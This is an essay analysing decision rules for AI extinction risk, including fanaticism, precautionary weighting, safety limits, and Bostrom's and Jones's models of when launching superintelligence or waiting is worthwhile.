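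The most natural way to be timid is to believe that the total value of the world has a ceiling. On that view, the importance of helping people today depends on what has happened elsewhere. If life in distant galaxies was wonderful enough long ago, the world is already near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost nothing. The view can also lead people to back long shots. For example, a society's history might seem excellent, while an unlikely conspiracy theory says it was full of horrors. One policy would help everyone alive if the accepted history is true, and another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Somebody who believes in a ceiling might choose the second, because if the accepted history is true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone would add very little value.

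Recklessness leads to Pascal's wager. A reckless person would give up any fixed number of years of life for a tiny chance of a long enough life. An infinite life would be better still, so they would also give up everything they have for a tiny chance of one.

They also run into trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. If A and B are two separate gambles of this kind, somebody who maximised expected value would give up whatever prize B paid in order to play A instead. Yet A cannot be better than B, because both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

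A person can find all of this baffling and still know what to think about a 1 percent risk. The devil's ticket has a better than 1 percent chance of working until the 4,603rd exchange, and being willing to go that far doesn't commit anyone to going on to the 50,000th.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In the main example, you can either spend $2,000 on malaria nets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research has some tiny chance, perhaps one in 10<sup>100</sup>, of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better, but admits to an intuition that it surely isn't.

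The essay argues that we should distrust that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are more relevant to AI than the positronium is, because someone who feels that a 1 percent chance of extinction is nothing to worry about may be rounding it down to zero. But a mistake about 1 percent is weak evidence that people are also mistaken about one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

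Wilkinson's most surprising argument is about the past. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so you prefer some modest good for certain to a tiny chance of an enormous one. Suppose you are also very unsure how good life was in the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley. If you care about the total value of the world, the value of those lives is part of the total whichever option you choose.

Adding this uncertainty to both options can reverse your choice. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. That is a very strong reason to take the long shot. But you also know that if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, you would switch back to the safe option, whatever they found. Fanatics avoid this inconsistency because they prefer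 the long shot from the start.

However, fanatics have a similar problem with the St Petersburg gambles. They know they would exchange B for A whatever they learned about B's prize, yet they have no reason to prefer A before they learn it. So Wilkinson has found a real drawback of rejecting fanaticism, but fanatics do not always avoid it.

Tarsney (2023) also argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people cannot completely reject fanaticism without giving up something very plausible. They would have to deny that preferences are never circular, deny that any outcome could be made better or worse, or reject a weak version of the principle that an option is better if it does better whatever happens.

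### One person's chance and everybody's

Thornley distinguished the chance of a disaster from the chance that one person's action prevents it, and a cut-off can give very different results for the two. In the earlier example, 10,000 people together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which is an average of one in a million each. If everyone applies Buffon's cut-off to their own contribution, none of them acts, and the world loses an expected 80 million lives. If they apply it to the group's contribution, they all act.

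In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people can ignore small probabilities and still give the far future great weight. One objection is that an individual's chance of making any difference is small enough to ignore. She replies that this reasoning leads to collective action problems like the one above.

Another objection is that the case for protecting the future relies on unlikely possibilities, such as settling space. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the EA Forum, Kosonen calculates that work on AI safety beats malaria nets if humanity lasts only another 265 years, with 11 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years. That is about 36 billion lives, without assuming that anyone settles space. The comparison still depends on how much the work lowers the risk, the figure that varied most between the estimates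 of a researcher's value.

Someone might object that a person can only choose their own action, so if the other 9,999 people have already made up their minds, their chances shouldn't count towards the last person's decision. This objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason against having a cut-off. Without a cut-off, it hardly matters whose chance we count, because each person's contribution looks worthwhile and so does the group's. The choice matters only because the cut-off gives one answer for the individual and another for the group.

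The mugger's argument still fails when many people are considered together. If a million people each paid a stranger who claimed to have magic powers, they would be barely more likely to save anyone than one person paying alone, because the same doubt about whether such powers exist applies to all of them. An EA Forum post compares work on existential risk to voting, where a single ballot is very unlikely to decide the result but a large number of ballots will. The comparison suits AI safety research only if researchers' contributions add up in the same way. If 10,000 researchers all rely on an idea with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the group's chance of success is also about one in a billion.

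### Giving catastrophes extra weight

Precautionary rules have the opposite effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, rejects the strongest version, under which governments block anything that might do serious harm. Blocking something might also do serious harm, so officials who followed the rule consistently could neither block it nor allow it.

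In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, under which officials should take seriously the expected loss from even an unlikely catastrophe. They should also pay extra for a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and should count the cost of the precaution and any dangers it creates. If they cannot estimate the probabilities, they may sometimes have good reason to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin.

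We can represent the margin of safety by a weight w, greater than 1, on catastrophic losses. The test for acting becomes

wpeL > C,

and the break-even probability falls from C/(eL) to C/(weL). In the earlier example, a halt that cost 100 million lives and removed half the risk was worthwhile only if the risk was above 2.5 percent. If w is 3, it is worthwhile above 0.83 percent, so a 1 percent risk is now enough.

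We can't determine the right value of w by experiment. One reason to set it above 1 is that humanity could not recover from extinction or learn from it. But if L includes future generations, it already counts much of what makes the permanence of extinction bad, and raising w for the same reason would count that twice.

American security policy provides a much cruder example. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind writes that Vice President Dick Cheney responded to reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon by saying that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

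Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is the same as setting w to 100. It leads to contradictions, because a military response may also have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and officials would then have to treat both disasters as certain.

Suskind links the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that the US government had given as its main reason for the war, which killed more than 100,000 people. Most precautions against unlikely threats turn out to be unnecessary, so this outcome alone does not show that the reasoning was bad. The deeper fault is that officials who treat a threat as certain have little reason to ask whether their response would remove it, or what else it might cause. An "even if" argument about AI can avoid this by keeping the probability at 1 percent in its calculations.

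### Making the developer show that the risk is low

For some dangerous technologies, regulators set a maximum probability of disaster and expect companies to show that they are below it. Under American and European rules for large airliners, any failure that could destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than around one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

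Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wants governments to treat advanced AI in a similar way. Governments would set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction, and developers would have to show that their systems meet that limit before going ahead.

Suppose the limit were one in 100 million a year. A 1 percent risk spread over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 times the limit. LeCun's 0.01 percent, spread over the same period, would be 1,000 times the limit. An argument for caution based on a limit like this can therefore survive far more discounting than any of the cost-benefit calculations.

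A limit also shifts the burden of proof. In a cost-benefit test, people who want to restrict AI have to supply a probability of disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply a reliable one. Under a limit, developers have to supply that probability, so doubt about its reliability keeps them from going ahead.

It is unclear how a developer could do this. Even aircraft engineers cannot do it by testing alone. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run the system without failure for about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how likely the backups are to fail at the same time.

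Nobody has a comparable method for a superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if every part worked as designed. A theoretical proof of safety would face the difficulty Ord and his colleagues described, because even a small chance of a mistake in the proof could keep the risk above the limit. A strict limit would therefore probably amount to a ban until somebody found a better way to measure the risk. Its supporters should be ready to justify the losses the ban would cause.

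### Risks that build up slowly

In her commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers a precautionary principle under which decision-makers should not choose policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. She doubts that this principle would lead to a ban on powerful AI, because the result depends on how many decisions officials consider together, which the principle does not specify.

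Suppose companies release 100 AI systems, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and regulators forbid any release with a risk above 0.1 percent. Each release is acceptable on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 1 percent, ten times the limit. Officials who look at single releases will see a large benefit and a negligible danger each time. Vredenburgh expects politicians to think in this short-term way, as they have about climate change. In the seat belt example, too, the cut-off makes sense for one journey but not for a lifetime of them.

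Some dangers do not come from any particular release. Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, in which AI spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. She compares this to a financial crisis. Over several decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Those that ran short could borrow from others, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. If AI risk builds up in the same way, there may be no frightening accident in time to prompt a ban. She recommends developing something like the stress tests that central banks use to find out how large a shock banks could survive.

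Cappelen and colleagues reply that politicians may well have this difficulty, but that applying the principle ideally would still lead to a ban at some point. Each year of development makes AI harder to give up, so part of the danger of later years should count against this year's decision to continue. And if the risk rises every year, it will eventually exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody can say exactly when.

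The reply works for accumulative risks, where the systems already in use keep adding to the danger, but not for a series of separate gambles. Once ten releases have passed without a catastrophe, the danger from those releases is over, and the eleventh still carries a risk of only 0.01 percent. Regulators who wait to act until the risk of the next release reaches 0.1 percent will never act. They would have to set a limit in advance on the total risk of the whole series and stop when it was reached, even though the next release looked no more dangerous than the last.

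### One halt under several rules

These rules disagree about an invented case in which AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. A worldwide halt would halve that risk but cause 100 million deaths by delaying medicine. The halt might also create its own risk of extinction, for example if countries went to war over enforcing it, or if people without advanced AI could not stop an engineered plague. The table shows results with this added risk at zero, 0.2 percent and 0.6 percent, including the net number of lives the halt saves for rules that produce such a number.

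| Rule | Halt adds no risk | Halt adds 0.2% | Halt adds 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting people now alive | No (−60 million) | No (−76 million) | No (−108 million) |
| The same, with deaths from extinction counting triple | Yes (+20 million) | No (−28 million) | No (−124 million) |
| Expected value, counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | Yes (+5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | Yes (+3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | No (−10<sup>13</sup>) |
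| One percent doctrine, applied to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict safety limit on AI developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Buffon's cut-off would make no difference to any row, because every probability in the example is above one in 10,000. It could still matter to a campaigner with a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the halt about, who might ignore that chance even if the halt were clearly worthwhile. Maximin ranks neither option above the other, since extinction is possible with or without the halt.

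Tripling the weight on extinction is enough to justify the halt if the halt adds no risk of its own. But the extra weight also applies to any risk the halt adds, so an added risk of 0.2 percent reverses the decision. If the added risk is 0.6 percent, the halt raises the total risk from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and giving extinction more weight makes the halt look worse. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the 100 million deaths hardly matter, and the answer depends almost entirely on which option has the lower total risk.

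The last two rules favour a halt in every column because they take no account of what the halt might cause. Supporters of a safety limit could say that people who create a danger have to justify it, but people who stop them do not. For example, a drug company has to show that its medicine is safe, but a patient doesn't have to justify declining it. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers. But it does not make the third halt any safer, so a government that adopted such a limit would still need its own estimate of what could go wrong in enforcing it.

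## The same reasoning applied to the benefits of AI

In the halt example, the deaths from delayed medicine were the downside of caution. People who want AI sooner start from those deaths. Nick Bostrom does so in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), and his argument can withstand enormous discounting. His earlier papers stressed the astronomical number of future lives, but here he considers only what would be best for people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

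About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great medical advance everyone now alive will die too. Bostrom therefore thinks building superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment.

### A 97 percent threshold

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. That works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

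(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

Now suppose a sceptic thinks that a successful launch has only a 1 percent chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years,

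and the threshold is 1 − 40/53.6, or about 25 percent. So somebody who divides the chance of the benefit by a hundred should still prefer launching to never launching, even at a one in five risk of killing everyone. If the risk were 1 percent, the chance of the 1,400 years could be as low as one in 3,400.

The argument survives the sceptical discount because the benefit is so large. If the benefit were only 60 years, the same discount would lower the threshold from 33 percent to 0.5 percent.

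A second kind of discounting weakens the argument much more. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years of life by an economist's rate of 1.5 or 3 percent a year, separately from the chance of dying before those years arrive. The table combines this discount with the sceptic's discount.

| Chance that success brings 1,400 years | Threshold, no time discount | 1.5% a year | 3% a year |
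|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 61% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 13% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 40 years of life count as about 18 and 1,400 years count as only 33, which is less than twice as much. The threshold is 25 percent with the sceptic's discount alone and 44 percent with the time discount alone, but less than 1 percent with both. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold with both discounts would rise to 2.5 percent.

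A discount rate of 3 percent a year is steep. It makes a year of life at the end of this century worth about a ninth of a year now, and few people would say that their own old age matters so little. But as Bostrom points out, most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so they do not value every extra year equally either.

### Launching now or waiting a year

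All these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. But people can also postpone a launch while researchers make it safer, as a heart patient can postpone an operation in the hope of a better surgeon.

Suppose a launch now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, so the average person has an 80 percent chance of getting the long life. If the world waits a year, some people die first. Bostrom uses a death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, so the chance of getting the long life becomes 0.975 × (1 − the new risk). The two options are equally good when

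1 − the new risk = 0.80 / 0.975 = 0.8205,

which is a risk of just under 18 percent. Another year therefore pays if it cuts the risk by more than about two percentage points. (The year that people live while they wait is worth less than a tenth of a point, so it makes little difference here.) In general, the necessary cut is roughly the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed.

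If the risk is 80 percent, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by half a percentage point, because most of the people who died waiting would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay would have to cut it by about 2.5 points, which is impossible because there is only 1 point to remove. On these assumptions, a 1 percent risk does not justify delaying the launch by a year, even if the delay would make it perfectly safe, so the claim that "even a 1 percent risk is unacceptable" is wrong in this case.

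But that result depends on a death rate that is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but it assumes the same risk of death every year, whereas most deaths come late in life. At the actual rate, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20 percent risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points, and a year that removed a 1 percent risk would be just worth waiting for. The error shrinks over longer delays, as the people now alive grow old.

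The sceptic's discount also makes delay less harmful. A year's delay that achieves nothing shortens the average person's expected life by about 27 years if success is certain to bring 1,400 years of life, but by less than a month if success has only a 1 percent chance of bringing them. At a 20 percent risk, the sceptic should therefore wait if another year of safety work would cut the risk by even 0.14 percentage points. Launching now is still better than never launching, because 20 percent is below the sceptic's 25 percent threshold, but it is worse than almost any useful delay.

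### Bostrom's waiting times

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk of launching now | Best wait, no time discount | Best wait, 3% time discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
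| 1% | 50% | none | 29 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 80% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above a certain level, which depends on the rate of progress. Without a time discount, that level is about 19 percent if researchers remove a tenth of the risk each year and about 3 percent if they remove half. The longest waits are justified when a system is very dangerous and progress is slow but steady. Faster progress makes the system safe enough sooner, while with almost no progress, people would die during the wait for little reduction in risk.

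Time discounting lengthens the waits because it reduces the present value of the centuries of life that people hope to gain. If the risk is 50 percent and never falls, the best choice at a discount rate of 3 percent a year is never to launch, since the risk is above the 44 percent threshold. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because impatient people would then dislike delaying it.

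Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore assumes that this work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. In these models, with a time discount of 3 percent, somebody facing a 20 percent risk should pause for at most 16 months. It can even be best to build the system quickly so that the productive pause starts sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

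Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence, so all these rates are guesses. The pauses are short because of the assumption that the easy gains come early. They would be too short if testing the real system mostly uncovered new problems.

When a reader took the simple model to mean that a 97 percent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so would be highly misleading. He said the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that it leaves out factors such as who gets the benefits and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. The paper also states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

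He does worry that a pause might go wrong in practice. Developers might move to less careful countries, military projects might continue in secret, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. A permanent ban would turn "launch or wait" back into "launch or never", the outcome wolajacy feared in arguing that lost momentum would be hard to recover.

A pause is worse than launching now if it is likely enough to become a permanent ban. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and halves each year. Launching now gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and waiting 2.6 years, the best delay, gives about 1,270. If a permanent ban leaves people with 40 years, the pause is still the better choice if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 12 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is higher has a serious argument against this pause, but they need to defend that figure.

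### Who and what the model leaves out

The most common objection is that Bostrom ignores people who have not yet been born. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 25 percent risk of extinction for a 1 percent chance of very long lives, humanity would have had less than one chance in ten of surviving.

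Bostrom replies that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one of several ethical theories given weight in a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth working out. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but anyone who quotes the waiting times as advice also has to count the possible future people whom the person-affecting view leaves out. Giving their interests even a little weight changes the waiting times a lot.

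One reader suggested a test in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. Under Bostrom's formula, people who care only about themselves would launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent. If they will sacrifice a tenth of their expected years, they can wait about 22 years, when the risk is 16 percent.

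The model also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, where he lets x stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A critic objected that almost nobody would agree to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and that gambling with extinction is even worse because it may leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would produce more unequal outcomes. His answer explains why someone might reject the lottery and accept the launch, but it doesn't address the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

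A failed launch could also be worse than death, and some readers worried about near misses in which people survive in permanent servitude. If failure led to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to about 49 percent.

DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objects instead that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, and that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom does model a world in which death rates have already fallen to the post-superintelligence level by the time anyone can launch. The best pause in that world is about 15 years if the system is available now, the risk is 50 percent and the time discount is 1.5 percent. But he treats this as a side case, and his main tables assume it will not happen.

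In his replies to readers, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks this progress has been slow so far and that new treatments might be expensive and hard to distribute worldwide. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the progress, which he sees as a reason to pause late rather than early.

The omitted chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life matters most to those who doubt that superintelligence would. Suppose ordinary medicine has a 10 percent chance of giving people now alive 1,400 years. Someone certain that superintelligence would do the same should lower the highest risk at which they would launch it only from 97 to 87 percent. A sceptic who gives superintelligence a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of ordinary medicine, should lower it from 25 to 6.5 percent.

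People also want things other than more years for themselves. A commenter mentions happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Bostrom points out that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He thinks AI could make the world easier to understand, since most people already use devices they don't understand. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has put off. That wish doesn't cancel out as family ties might, because far fewer people want the world to end.

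In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, is angrier about the paper. He thinks the restriction to living people lets Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He notes that in some cases the paper recommends launching at once with a 95 percent risk. In the basic model, this happens only if waiting would never make the launch any safer.

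Häggström's better point is about consent. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more obvious, because operating on an unwilling patient is a crime, however good the odds.

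As far as is known, Bostrom has not answered Häggström directly, but he did reply to a commenter who made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison. He said that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. That is true, but the paper also gives a reason to care who decides. The old and the ill have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and no single date is best for everyone.

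### Wealth and longer life

The benefits Bostrom considers are mostly extra years of life. Charles Jones, the economist who later modelled spending on AI safety, has also asked how much risk the other benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer and on whether AI helps them live longer.

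Jones first imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending the world in each year that people use it. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. The 1 percent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so another year of AI is worthwhile. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent and people should never start using the AI.

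As people grow richer, they value staying alive more highly relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that its total benefit has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

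In a second model, the danger comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, which depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called gamma. At a gamma of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rates halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and death rates halved |
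|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figures for unlimited consumption look surprisingly low when gamma is 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth 6, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. To move from 6 to 7, people should accept at most a one-in-seven risk. Ordinary economic growth would provide roughly half of that gain anyway, so the threshold is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

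This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After discounting for time, the longer life expectancy makes the future worth a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25 percent risk. So a disagreement about acceptable risk may be about whether AI will cure diseases or mainly make people richer.

None of these benefits survives as heavy a discount as Bostrom's. With gamma at 2, the threshold falls from 29 percent to 0.4 percent if the AI has only a 1 percent chance of bringing both fast growth and lower death rates and otherwise changes nothing. For growth alone, it falls from 4.9 percent to 0.05 percent. Doubling people's lifespans is a very large benefit, but it is far smaller than multiplying their remaining years by 35.

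Jones also leaves out the option of waiting, though he notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), adds pauses. An error in the original code hid some of the best answers. After correcting it in August 2025, Houlden found cases in which a pause is worthwhile.

### When both arguments survive

Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Someone sceptical of the benefits can give the 1,400 years only a 1 percent chance, and launching is still better for people now alive than never launching, because the break-even extinction risk is then about 25 percent. Someone sceptical of the danger can divide the 10 percent risk by a hundred, and with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake the expected loss is still 10<sup>13</sup> lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.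 Both arguments survive a hundredfold discount, but one is for launching and the other is against it.

Counting future people does not always favour caution. Jones considers a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI would double their lifespans. The population would eventually double too, so someone who wants to maximise years of happy life should accept up to a 50 percent risk. Lives of 1,400 years instead of 73 would justify a risk of 95 percent, nearly as high as Bostrom's. If instead the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, the total years of life would not change, and longevity would justify no risk.

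These figures also compare launching with never launching. Counting future generations changes the answer much more when waiting is possible. As in the halt example, deaths during a delay hardly matter once future lives count, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs that chance against the reduction in AI risk from waiting. The rule for waiting is the same as before, except that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the yearly death rate. Toby Ord's estimates put the risk from everything except AI at about 1 in 15 per century, or roughly 0.07 percent a year. At a launch risk of 20 percent, waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

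| Choice, if the launch risk is 20% | People now alive | Future generations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now or never | Launch | Launch if longer lives add enough people, otherwise refuse |
| Launch now or in a year | Wait if the year cuts the risk by 2 points (0.6 at the actual death rate) | Wait if it cuts the risk by 0.05 points |

Two people could agree that the risk is 20 percent, that success would certainly bring 1,400 years and that another year of research would lower the risk to 19.9 percent. If one counts only the living and the other also counts future generations, the first should launch now and the second should wait. If they came to believe that a pause would end in a permanent ban, the second might also want to launch now, even though neither had changed their estimate of p(doom).
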